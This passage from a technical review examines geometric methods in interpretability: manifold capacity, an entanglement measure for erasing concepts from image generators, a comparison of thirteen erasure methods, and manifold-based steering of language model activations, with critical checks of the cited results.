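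### Causal role, completeness and exclusivity

A swap that passes these checks shows that the region has a causal role on the tested inputs. The weekday questions all had the same wording, so the result may not extend to a story in which someone postpones a Monday appointment. A model could also use the circle for arithmetic and something else for recalling which day a festival falls on.

A successful swap doesn't show that the model uses only that region for the concept. Other tokens and layers may hold copies, and so may the rest of the activation at the same token, which is why Engels and colleagues replaced the rest with its average. Swapping the day within the plane can work despite these copies, but deleting the plane would leave them in place. If ablating the region has no effect, the model may still use it, because components that are normally inactive can take over when another stops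 working. GPT-2 has backup heads of this kind for picking the right name.

A successful swap does not show that the region represents only one concept. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace may carry many features besides the ones used to find it. They considered deletion more justified for character counts because that subspace is active most of the time, so other features are less likely to share it. This reasoning doesn't apply to concepts that appear only occasionally, such as horses or weekdays.

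## Measuring overlap with neighbouring concepts before an edit

An edit to a region that several concepts share can damage all of them. Removing "horse" from an image model, for example, may also spoil its donkeys. Researchers would like to predict this collateral damage from how close the concepts' regions are. They often describe concepts that don't interfere as "separable", but the word has at least three meanings:

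- Two concepts are *linearly separable* if a flat boundary divides their activations.
- They are *disjoint* if no activation lies in both regions.
- They are *independently editable* if an edit can change one and leave the other as it was.

Linear separability is a stricter condition than disjointness. Two regions can share no points and still have no hyperplane that separates them, as in the earlier example of striped and plain animals at the corners of a square.

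Whether two concepts can be edited independently depends on the edit as well as on their regions. Suppose a model places horses at (5, 1) and donkeys at (5, −1), where the first coordinate represents their shared body shape. Setting the second coordinate to −1 turns horses into donkeys and leaves donkeys unchanged, but setting the first coordinate to 0 destroys both. Concepts whose regions overlap, such as "horse" and "snow", can also be edited independently if their directions are perpendicular.

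### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity theory, set out in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), measures linear separability for many concepts at once. Its "object manifolds" are concept regions. If P of these regions lie in a space of N dimensions and each is labelled plus or minus at random, a flat boundary can usually separate the plus regions from the minus regions when P/N is small. As P/N grows, the probability that such a boundary exists falls sharply from almost 1 to almost 0. The value of P/N at which it falls is the capacity, α.

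Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, give α a limit of 2 if each region is a single point and 2/M if each region consists of M unrelated points. With 50 activations per concept in a 768-dimensional space, a flat boundary could therefore separate 1,536 concepts if each shrank to a point, but only about 31 if each were just a random group of activations. A measured capacity means little unless it is compared with the value for shuffled labels.

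Capacity depends on the regions' radius, their dimension, and the correlation between their centres. The radius and dimension depend only on certain points, called anchor points. A boundary that just manages to separate the regions is determined by at most one anchor point from each, and different labellings of the regions produce different anchor points. The radius measures how widely a region's anchor points spread, and the dimension measures how many directions they spread in.

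For regions shaped like ellipsoids there are simple formulas, which Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues (2023) give in *Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations*. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the standard deviations along the ellipsoid's axes, in units of the centroid's distance from the origin, then

R = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

D = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If the centres are nearly uncorrelated, capacity falls as R√D grows, and R√D is the sum of a region's standard deviations along its axes. A region with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis has R = 1, D = 1 and R√D = 1. A region with a standard deviation of 0.5 along each of four axes also has R = 1, but D = 4 and R√D = 2. Regions of the second shape are harder to separate, although their size R is the same.

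Neighbouring concepts tend to have correlated centres. In *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022) calculated how this affects capacity for spheres. If every pair of centres has correlation ψ, the spheres behave as if their centres' distances from the origin were multiplied by √(1 − ψ). At ψ = 0.75 this halves the distances, which lowers capacity as much as doubling every radius would. Correlation between the spheres' axes effectively shrinks the radii, which raises capacity. An earlier correction for correlated centres overestimated capacity in the later layers of an image network, so older figures for those layers may be too high.

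The first applications compared layers. Cohen and colleagues studied AlexNet, an early image classifier, on pictures of 50 kinds of object at a time. The average dimension of the regions fell from above 80 in the first layers to about 20 in the last, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8, so capacity rose. An untrained copy of the network hardly improved from layer to layer, and there was no improvement when the labels were shuffled.

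Language models are less uniform, and their deepest layer does not always keep concepts furthest apart. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applied the theory to BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. At hidden words, the capacity for words and parts of speech rose through the layers as the model predicted the missing word. At visible words, it was highest at the input and then fell as the layers mixed in information from the surrounding text.

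Separability also changes from token to token. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate nested true/false expressions step by step. For each intermediate result, they measured how separable the activations for "true" were from those for "false". At layer 20, separability peaked just before the model wrote the result, faded, and peaked again less strongly when a later step used the result. Between the peaks, linear probes could still read the result. Separability measured at one token may therefore not hold at the token to be edited.

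Capacity also averages over random labellings, most of which are irrelevant to an edit. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) uses a version that separates each class from all the rest, which is closer to what an editor needs. Neither version shows which neighbours an edit would damage or how much of the target's region they share.

### The entanglement coefficient

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measure the part that neighbouring concepts share. They work mainly with Stable Diffusion v1.4, which turns random noise into an image by gradually removing noise, and they run it for 50 steps. At each step, cross-attention layers bring in information from the text prompt. For each prompt, the researchers take the output of one such layer in the middle of the network at step 25 and average it over all image positions to get one vector.

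Wang and colleagues count a concept as present if it appears in the image that the model draws. Because a set of separate points has no volume, they widen the concept's region R to R^ρ, which includes everything within a distance ρ of it. The entanglement coefficient of a target concept u is then

κ = volume of (R_u^ρ ∩ the widened regions of all other concepts) / volume of R_u^ρ

It runs from 0, for a concept that shares nothing, to 1. (The kernel of Crabbé and van der Schaar has the same symbol but is unrelated.)

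Nobody can compute volumes like these in a space with so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples:

1. Write 50 prompts from shared templates for the target, for ten likely neighbours and for three unrelated controls, changing only the concept word. Record one activation per prompt.
2. Compute the distance between every two centroids, where distance means 1 minus the cosine similarity. Keep the candidates whose distance from the target falls in the lowest quarter of all these distances.
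3. Set ρ to the median distance between two of the target's own activations.
4. Count the share of the target's activations that have some neighbour's activation within ρ. This share is the estimate κ̂.

In a small example with activations on a line and ordinary distance, the target's activations are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Of the ten distances between them, four are 1, three are 2, two are 3 and one is 4, so ρ = 2. A neighbour with activations at 5, 6 and 7 covers the target's activations at 3 and 4, so κ̂ = 2/5 = 0.4. A second neighbour, with one activation at −2, covers the target's activation at 0 and raises κ̂ to 0.6. A third, with one activation at 5.5, covers only the target's activation at 4, which is already covered, so κ̂ stays at 0.6.

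The estimate κ̂ measures closeness relative to the target's spread, so a high value doesn't show that the regions intersect. In this example, κ̂ for the first neighbour is 0.4, but a boundary at 4.5 perfectly separates that neighbour from the target. The estimate also depends on which concept is the target. If the neighbour at 5, 6 and 7 is the target instead, ρ is 1 and κ̂ is 1/3.

The table gives κ̂ for the five main concepts. Wang and colleagues use the values at step 25.

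| Concept | Step 10 | Step 25 | Step 40 | Neighbours found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |
| Bear | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Horse | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Cat | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Castle | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.20 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |

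Five more concepts fall within the gap: snake (0.37), fish (0.52), tree (0.63), butterfly (0.66) and car (0.83). Horse has seven neighbours and castle has six, so the number of neighbours doesn't determine the value. Mares cover 78 percent of the horse activations, donkeys 41 percent and mules 22 percent. No neighbour of castle covers more than 12 percent of the castle activations.

That last figure conflicts with another result. When Wang and colleagues made the rule for choosing neighbours stricter or looser, the number of neighbours for castle varied from 1 to 9, but they report that κ̂ stayed at 0.27. A single neighbour that covers at most 12 percent can't give a κ̂ of 0.27, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. This weakens the claim that κ̂ is insensitive to the choice of neighbours.

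With 50 activations, a share near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06. The data therefore separate castle from the four animals at step 25, but barely separate bear, horse and cat from one another. Because the templates are shared, the estimate also depends on how varied they are. More varied scenes increase the distances among a concept's own activations, which raises ρ, so neighbours count as overlapping at greater distances.

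Castle's value of 0.77 at step 10 is a bigger problem, because it makes castle look about as entangled as horse. Perhaps the model represents castles and palaces similarly while the image is still mostly noise. But an edit to the weights acts at every step, and there is no reason to treat step 25 as the one that determines the damage. The values also vary by layer. Over six layers, castle ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 and cat from 0.36 to 0.78, and at one layer castle scored higher than cat. Wang and colleagues rely on the order of the concepts, which is fairly stable, rather than the values.

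### The trade-off theorem

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem that is meant to turn overlap into a minimum amount of collateral damage. It has four quantities:

- κ is the entanglement coefficient of the target.
- ε is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Perfect removal means ε = 0.
- γ is a limit on how far the edit moves the activations of prompts about other concepts, on average, with each concept counting equally.
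- L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of distance between activations.

The theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

For horse, with κ = 0.81, ε = 0.05 and a measured L of 0.174, the activations of prompts about other concepts would have to move by at least 4.4 on average. If κ is above zero, no edit could remove the target perfectly and leave all other activations unchanged.

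The proof has three steps:

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produces the target, and the proof takes the probability of this to be 1. Afterwards it is at most ε. Since the probability falls by at least 1 − ε, and by no more than L per unit of distance, the activation must move by at least Δ = (1 − ε)/L.
2. A share κ of the target's widened region also belongs to other concepts. Assume that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts have activations in this overlap. These activations lie in the target's widened region, so they move by at least Δ as well.
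3. The other activations move by zero or more, so the average movement is at least κΔ.

The assumption in the second step treats two different shares as the same. κ is the share of the target's region that lies in the overlap, but the proof depends on the share of other concepts' prompts that fall there. Suppose the target is "horse", its region runs from 0 to 10 on a line, and prompts about everything else are spread evenly from 2 to 102. The overlap runs from 2 to 10, so κ is 0.8, but only 8 percent of the other prompts fall in it.

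The assumption also fails in the experiments. The classifier uses 65 labels, which leaves 64 concepts besides horse, seven of them its neighbours. Wang and colleagues argue that concepts outside the neighbourhood barely overlap with the target. Even if every prompt about the seven neighbours fell in the horse region, those prompts would make up only 7/64, or 11 percent, of all non-horse prompts. The guaranteed movement therefore shrinks from 0.81Δ to at most about 0.11Δ. One could repair this step by averaging over the neighbours alone and replacing κ with the share of their activations that lie in the target's region, which is easy to estimate from the same samples.

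The proof has a second gap, which is harder to close. Activations in the horse region have to move because the edit must remove the horse from their images. A prompt for a donkey never produced a horse, so nothing forces its activation to move. The proof includes it by assuming that nearby activations move in similar ways, but ρ, the typical distance between two horse activations, isn't small. An edit could also affect horse and donkey prompts differently based on the text or another layer, even if their activations at the chosen layer are almost the same.

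Another part of the proof also uses one layer to represent the whole network, because L relates the finished image to the activation at that layer. SEOT, a removal method that alters the numerical encoding of the prompt, caused no measurable change in the activation at a later layer that Wang and colleagues checked, yet it stopped 83 percent of prompts that name the target from producing it. L would have to be huge to cover a case like this at that layer, and the theorem would then guarantee almost nothing. Wang and colleagues call L an effective constant of the full network, but they estimate it at single layers.

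They obtained the value of 0.174 by comparing pairs of prompts in the unedited model. Later they took STEREO, the most aggressive removal method they tested, and computed for each concept the L that makes the theorem an exact equality. The five results lie between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and they take this agreement as a sign that STEREO does no more collateral damage than the theorem requires. There are several reasons to doubt this:

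- The two estimates of L are in different units. The larger one comes from averaged activations in the middle layer, and the smaller one from full activations in a later layer.
- The agreement depends on combining κ̂ from the middle layer with movement in the later layer. At the later layer, κ̂ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With these values, L is more than three times as large for castle as for cat.
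- With L = 0.0034, the activations of dog's neighbours would have to move by about 250. A method called AdvUnlearn removed 96 percent of dogs and moved them by only 124. Allowing for its weaker removal on indirect prompts lowers the required movement to about 210, which is still far more.

Even a correct version of the theorem would show only how far activations must move, not whether images get worse. L limits how much an image can change when an activation moves, but the image may not change at all, so donkey activations might move without making images of donkeys any worse. The theorem also uses the worst case over all prompts, so if a single prompt still reliably produces a horse, ε is 1 and the guaranteed movement is zero.

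The measurements are more convincing than the theorem. After the TRUST method removed the concept "horse", activations for horse prompts had moved by 15.8 on average, compared with 8.8 for pony, donkey and deer prompts and 3.1 for castle and car prompts. Activations for neighbouring concepts moved further than those for unrelated ones under all six methods tested this way. Spillover to neighbours is therefore well supported for current methods, but the theorem doesn't establish that every method must cause it.

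### Thirteen removal methods compared

Wang and colleagues applied thirteen methods to the five main concepts, generated images from several kinds of prompts, and labelled the images with a classifier. *Removal* is the share of images that the classifier labels as something other than the target when the prompt names the target. *Leakage* is the share that it still labels as the target when the prompt is indirect, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack. *Neighbour preservation* is the classifier's accuracy on images of the neighbours, as a percentage of its accuracy before the edit.

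| Method | How it works | Removal | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | switches off sparse autoencoder features | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| EDiff | fine-tunes for removal and retention together | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| UCE | computes new attention weights from a formula | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| ESD | fine-tunes the model away from the concept | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| SEOT | alters the encoded prompt | 82.6 | 85.1 |
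| SAFREE | filters the concept out of the encoded prompt | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SalUn | fine-tunes the weights most tied to the concept | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| TRUST | fine-tunes only neurons tied to the concept | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | fine-tunes against prompts that restore the concept | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| RECE | applies formulas against encodings that restore the concept | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| CPE | trains extra gates that protect other concepts | 99.6 | 71.9 |
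| SLD | steers every denoising step away from the concept | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | suppresses a whole subspace that restores the concept | 99.8 | 18.0 |

Averaged over the concepts, no method reached both 90 percent removal and 80 percent preservation. (SAeUron's averages omit castle, which its released features don't cover.) STEREO reduced leakage to 3.5 percent, but the model lost most of its ability to draw the neighbours. When STEREO removed horse, the model also kept only 27 percent of its accuracy on unrelated concepts. STEREO's average of 99.8 percent for removal doesn't match its results for the individual concepts, which average 98.5 percent, though the difference barely affects the comparison.

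UCE preserved the neighbouring concepts best, but about one in five prompts naming the target still produced it, and its results varied widely between concepts. TRUST fell less than four points short of the preservation threshold. Its standard deviation over the five concepts was 9, so these results give no reason to think a slightly better method couldn't pass.

Methods that remove a target about equally well also differ greatly in how much they preserve its neighbours. CPE and STEREO both removed more than 99 percent of the target by the main figures, but CPE preserved 72 percent of the neighbours and STEREO 18 percent. Most of STEREO's damage must therefore come from the method rather than from unavoidable overlap.

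The choice of neighbours is a deeper problem. All five neighbours of "dog" are kinds of dog, and the neighbours of "horse" include mares and stallions. A model that can no longer draw any dog should also fail to draw labradors, so the comparison counts part of a thorough removal as damage. This is hard to see in the results because the classifier gives each image only one label, treating "labrador" and "dog" as alternatives. If the model draws a mare when prompted with "a horse", the removal even counts as successful. Donkeys and zebras are a fairer test for "horse". Wang and colleagues show that STEREO spoils images of both, but they don't report preservation separately for each neighbour.

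### Whether the estimate predicts the damage

For two of the methods, preservation falls exactly in the order of κ̂:

| Concept | κ̂ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD | SEOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 98.2 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 | 82.0 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 | 97.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 | 84.2 |

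STEREO and AdvUnlearn remove the concept thoroughly because they train against attempts to restore it, and overlap should matter most for methods like these. ESD shows no such pattern and preserved dog's neighbours best of all, but it also left a quarter of the dogs in place. The exact order for STEREO and AdvUnlearn is partly due to chance, given the sampling error in κ̂ for the animals.

Wang and colleagues tested four methods on the five additional concepts. Average preservation again fell as κ̂ rose, but only from 65.0 percent for snake to 58.8 percent for car. Within individual methods, the rank correlations between κ̂ and preservation ranged from −0.2 to −0.7, which could easily happen by chance with only five concepts. Removal also varied (EDiff removed only 32 percent of trees), so the averages mix strong and weak edits.

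In the results reported for single concepts, three combinations of method and concept passed both thresholds: SEOT on castle, AdvUnlearn on castle, and ESD on snake. Castle and snake also have the lowest κ̂. Wang and colleagues therefore propose κ̂ as a check before an edit, since it requires only the unedited model. The check would have to cover several layers and steps, because at step 10 castle, the easiest concept to remove cleanly, has about the same κ̂ as horse.

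The test on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.4, covered only ESD and three concepts. Preservation was 90.9 percent for cat (κ̂ = 0.65), 85.0 for castle (0.72) and 77.1 for dog (0.92). This is the predicted order, but three concepts would fall into it by chance one time in six. Castle's κ̂ also rose from 0.27 to 0.72 between the two models, so an estimate from one model can't be used for another.

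FLUX, a newer image model, processes text and image together and lacks the kind of cross-attention layer used for the original overlap estimate. A substitute estimate came out close to 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so it can't distinguish neighbours from unrelated concepts. The erasure method ESD removed 78 to 85 percent of dogs, cats and castles, but preservation fell to between 36 and 41 percent for neighbouring concepts, while it stayed at 95 percent or higher for unrelated ones. In the network that encodes FLUX's prompts, the estimate showed no overlap for the same concepts, so a check there would have missed this damage to neighbours.

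## Changing a concept's value by moving along its curve

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, and someone wants to change Monday into Thursday gradually. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 from the centre of the circle and isn't close to any day: it is 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday. The path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, and its midpoint is 0.45 from each of them.

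Linear steering moves an activation from Monday to Thursday along a straight line, while manifold steering follows the arc on which the days lie. Both end at the same point, so the choice between them affects only the intermediate activations. Halfway along the arc, the activation falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, as it should, but halfway along the line it may not represent any day.

### Two paths between the same endpoints

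Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations at the start and the end, and let t run from 0 to 1. Linear steering passes through the activations

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

Manifold steering needs a fitted curve s, which turns a position u into an activation s(u). If h₀ and h₁ have positions u₀ and u₁, the path is

s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

On the circle, u is an angle and s(u) is the point (cos u, sin u). Shafran and colleagues steered part of the way towards a region's centroid, which also follows a straight line.

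Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two paths in Llama 3.1 8B, using the splines they had fitted through the centroids of weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each task, they took up to 50 pairs of values and placed 50 points along each path from one centroid to the other. They inserted each point as the layer 28 activation at the last token of each of 16 prompts, and recorded the model's next-word probabilities.

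Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, words unrelated to the concept had a higher combined probability than any single value of the concept. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* also reports that, for weekdays, the model's predictions partway along the straight line weren't days.

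### Scoring the answers

Wurgaft and colleagues measure how natural the answers are by comparing them with the answers the model gives without intervention. They add up the probabilities of all spellings of each value and assign the remaining probability to a category called "other". The comparison uses the curve they had fitted through the square roots of the model's average probabilities. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so the points lie on a sphere, and an ordinary spline would leave the sphere between them. The researchers therefore fit the spline on a plane that touches the sphere, then map it back onto the sphere.

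The overlap between two distributions p and q is the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ) over all answers. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no answer in common. Two standard distances follow from it:

Hellinger distance = √(1 − overlap)

Bhattacharyya distance = −ln(overlap)

For example, suppose the model is normally certain of its answer, and an edit makes it assign probability 0.5 each to Monday and Thursday. The nearest points on the answer curve are full certainty in Monday and full certainty in Thursday. The overlap with either is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so the Hellinger distance is 0.54 and the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.35. An even split between Tuesday and Wednesday would be at a distance of about zero by both measures, because the curve runs between those two days.

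The *output energy* of a path is the sum of the Bhattacharyya distances from each of its 50 points to the nearest point on the answer curve, and lower energy means a more natural path.

| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The energy along the curve is 33 to 39 percent of the energy along the straight line, depending on the task, and the differences are far larger than the standard errors. For weekdays, though, both energies are small. If the answers at just three of the 50 points were split evenly between Monday and Thursday, those points would add up to more than the line's energy of 0.93, so most of the line gives fairly natural answers. For ages, it would take about 39 such points to reach the line's energy of 13.49.

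The energy doesn't measure whether the answers change in the right order. A path on which the answer jumped straight from Monday to Thursday would have an energy of almost zero, even though such jumps are the researchers' main criticism of linear steering. The parts of the answer curve between the centroids are also a guess. An even mix of Tuesday and Wednesday counts as natural whether or not the model ever gives such an answer, and this assumption favours a method that moves from neighbour to neighbour.

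The position of the edit matters too. After layer 28, only three or four layers remain before the model predicts the next word, so the correlations of 0.89 to 0.999 reported earlier between activation distances and answer distances are less surprising than they would be in the middle of the network. The researchers point out that they manipulated answers rather than intermediate quantities the model uses to reach them.

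### What the edit overwrites

The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Linear steering replaced all of it with a point between two centroids, while manifold steering replaced only the first 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation.

This makes no difference for weekdays and letters, because there are so few prompts that 64 components capture all the differences between them. For months, the part outside the 64 components is probably small, but for ages it could be much larger, because there are many prompts. So for ages, the gap between 5.21 and 13.49 combines the effect of the path with the effect of replacing more of the activation.

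In the weekday experiment, the activations can vary with the starting day and the number of days to add, as well as with the answer. Both methods replaced this other information with averages, so the experiment can't show whether moving along the curve leaves other concepts unchanged.

A gentler edit would add only the difference between two points on the curve to the prompt's activation x:

x + s(u₁) − s(u₀)

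A spline through seven centroids stays within six dimensions, so this edit would leave everything outside them unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of edit when they changed Claude's count of the characters in a line, but Wurgaft and colleagues didn't report one.

### When a curve is worth fitting

To replace Monday with Thursday, one can insert Thursday's centroid without using a curve. A curve becomes useful for values that have no centroid, such as ages missing from the examples. The language experiments didn't test this, since every value had its own centroid. One could test it by leaving out the ages from 40 to 50, fitting the curve through the rest, and trying to steer to 45.

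The comparison also gives the curve more information than the line, because the spline passes through all seven centroids in order and the straight line uses only two. A closer comparison would be with a chain of straight segments from each centroid to the next. On the circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the segment between Tuesday and Wednesday is 0.90 from the centre, compared with 1 for the arc and 0.22 for the direct line. In this example, most of the improvement comes from using the order of the days rather than from bending the path between them.

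The straight-line baseline also differs somewhat from the usual method, which adds a fixed steering vector to whatever activation the prompt produces. The baseline replaces that activation with an average.

### From answers back to activations

In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the answer curve and searched for activations that would make the model give those answers, so they didn't have to assume a path through activation space. They described the unknown path as a spline through ten adjustable points in the first 32 principal components, starting from the straight line. An optimiser then moved the points to minimise the Hellinger distance between the model's answers and the targets at 20 places along the path. They call the result a *pullback*.

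They then measured how closely it follows the fitted activation curve:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the path to the curve) / (sum of squared distances from the path to its own mean)

| Task | Pullback path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search moved from the line towards the activation curve in all four tasks, although it had no access to the curve between the endpoints.

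This test supports the curve more directly than the steering comparison did, because the search didn't follow a fitted curve. The fit is much weaker for ages, where less than half of the path's variation follows the curve.

Many different activations can produce the same answer, which limits what the test shows. For weekdays, the target is eight probabilities that add up to 1, which places seven constraints on 32 numbers. The search finds one of many solutions, probably one near its starting line. In three of the tasks, the researchers had to add a penalty to keep the search away from unusually long activations. The R² also measures fit only in the directions in which the fitted curve extends, so departures in other directions don't lower it.

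### Surfaces, and a car in a valley

A concept with two coordinates needs a surface instead of a curve. In the artificial tasks that placed nouns on a grid or a cylinder, distances along the fitted activation surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the answer surface. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. In plots averaged over five prompts, moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the position in one direction of the grid and hardly affected the other.

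Uncertainty can act as a second coordinate too. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday, and the model became less certain of its answer as the number grew. They averaged the activations separately for 1 to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 15 and 16 to 20 added days, and the averages formed a stack of circles resembling a curved cylinder. Moving around any of the first three circles moved the model's answer through the weekdays in order, and the answers were less certain on the circles for larger numbers.

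The researchers also returned to the network that predicts images of a car in a valley. Its encoder turns each image into 64 numbers, and they fitted a curve through the average activations for 100 ranges of the car's position. Moving along this curve produced images of a car driving smoothly uphill, without the garbled images and jumps that the straight path produced.

Those images are good evidence, but the accompanying statistics are not, because the "answers" are probabilities that the researchers computed from the activation's distance to points on the fitted curve. The two curves agree almost perfectly (0.99) largely because the researchers used one to define the other. In the reverse test, the search reduced the average distance from the curve from 2.22 to 0.29, but matching those probabilities already requires moving towards the curve.

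### Three ways to measure the length of a step

Wurgaft and colleagues treat all of these methods as shortest paths that differ in how they measure length. A metric G is a matrix that may change from point to point, and it gives a tiny step δ the length √(δᵀGδ). The length of a path is the sum of its steps. Each choice of G makes a different path the shortest:

- *Flat metric.* G is the identity matrix, so every step has its ordinary length and the shortest path is a straight line.
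- *Density metric.* G is the identity matrix divided by αp(h) + β, where p(h) is high where natural activations are common. Steps through empty regions count as longer, so the shortest path tends to follow the data.
- *Pullback metric.* G = JᵀJ + εI, where J holds the derivatives of the square roots of the answer probabilities with respect to the activation. A step counts as long if it changes the answer a lot. The small term εI gives some length to steps that don't change the answer at all.

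The weekday circle shows how the density metric works. If p is 1 on the circle and 0 elsewhere, with α = 0.99 and β = 0.01, steps off the circle count as ten times their ordinary length. The straight line from Monday to Thursday, which is 1.95 long, then counts as 19.5, while the arc counts as 2.69. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.6, the line counts as only 2.5, so it is shorter than the arc. The metric leads to manifold steering only if the constants lengthen paths through empty space enough to make the arc shorter.

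In the language experiments, the researchers did not compute the density metric. They moved along the spline and treated it as the path the metric would give. Their claim that the density and pullback metrics give roughly the same paths is based on the R² values from the reverse test.

### Moving an estimate without widening it

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, study a continuous concept. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as 533, 460, 689, 432. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one came close to the distribution that produced the list. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could read its estimates of the mean and standard deviation directly from its output.

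Activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, formed a smooth curve. A probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means worked less well on pairs further along the curve, as expected if no single direction represents the mean everywhere on the curve.

Adding half of the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300 moved the mean estimate from 300 to 500, but made the standard deviation much larger than 100. Moving along a spline through the centroids instead kept the output much closer to the intended distribution.

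An average of two distributions shows how such widening can happen. An equal mixture of normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100 has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is about 224. Straight lines don't have to produce mixtures, however. The logarithm of a normal distribution is

−n²/2σ² + nμ/σ² − μ²/2σ²

The last term is the same for every number n, so it drops out when the model turns its scores into probabilities. The rest changes linearly with the mean μ. If we ignore the final rescaling of the activation, a model with exactly normal outputs could therefore move its mean in a straight line at the last layer without changing the spread. The widening comes from how Llama represents these distributions, and the experiment was needed to find it.

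A wide distribution can also be natural, since the model passes through states of high uncertainty without any intervention. When Sarfati and colleagues switched a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its standard deviation grew at first and took about 300 tokens to settle. Linear steering may therefore have stayed near the natural-activation manifold, even though it left the curve for a standard deviation of 100. The spline is preferable here because it changes the mean and largely leaves the spread alone.

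### Learning the metric without labels

All the splines so far need a labelled value for each prompt and a decision about whether the curve is open or closed. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, try to do without either. They train a small network φ, called an encoder, to turn each activation into a short list of numbers. For two prompts i and j, the training minimises

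(‖φ(hᵢ) − φ(hⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² · exp(−0.1dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the Hellinger distance between the model's answers to the two prompts. Prompts with similar answers end up with similar codes. (Further terms train the encoder to preserve enough information to rebuild the activation and to match the answers themselves.) The encoder's derivatives then take the place of J in the pullback metric, and an optimiser adjusts 50 points between two activations to find the shortest path.

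The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but it does not need labelled prompts or the order of the days. Steering to a chosen day still requires labels, because the experiments use labelled centroids as endpoints.

Oozeer and colleagues tested the method on the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They used several wordings for each question, which gave 1,029 weekday prompts from 49 questions. The energies below are on a different scale from those in the earlier table. The line and the spline share a final probability column because their results are identical.

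| Task | Energy: line | Energy: spline | Energy: learned metric | Final probability of target: line and spline | Final probability of target: learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The learned metric has the lowest energy for weekdays and months and the highest for letters and ages. It always gives the target the highest final probability, but the path can't be the reason, because all three paths end at the same centroid. The difference must come from how much of the activation each method replaces. The learned metric replaces all 4,096 numbers, while the line and the spline replace only 64 principal components. The part they leave unchanged varies from prompt to prompt because the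 prompts have so many wordings.

Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal. They also trained 15 versions of the encoder for weekdays and 7 for months on the same 64 components. Each version had almost the same energy as the straight line and exactly the same final probability. When all the methods replaced the same 64 components, the choice of path made no measurable difference on weekdays, even for the spline. They leave the missing control, a straight line that replaces the whole activation, to future work.

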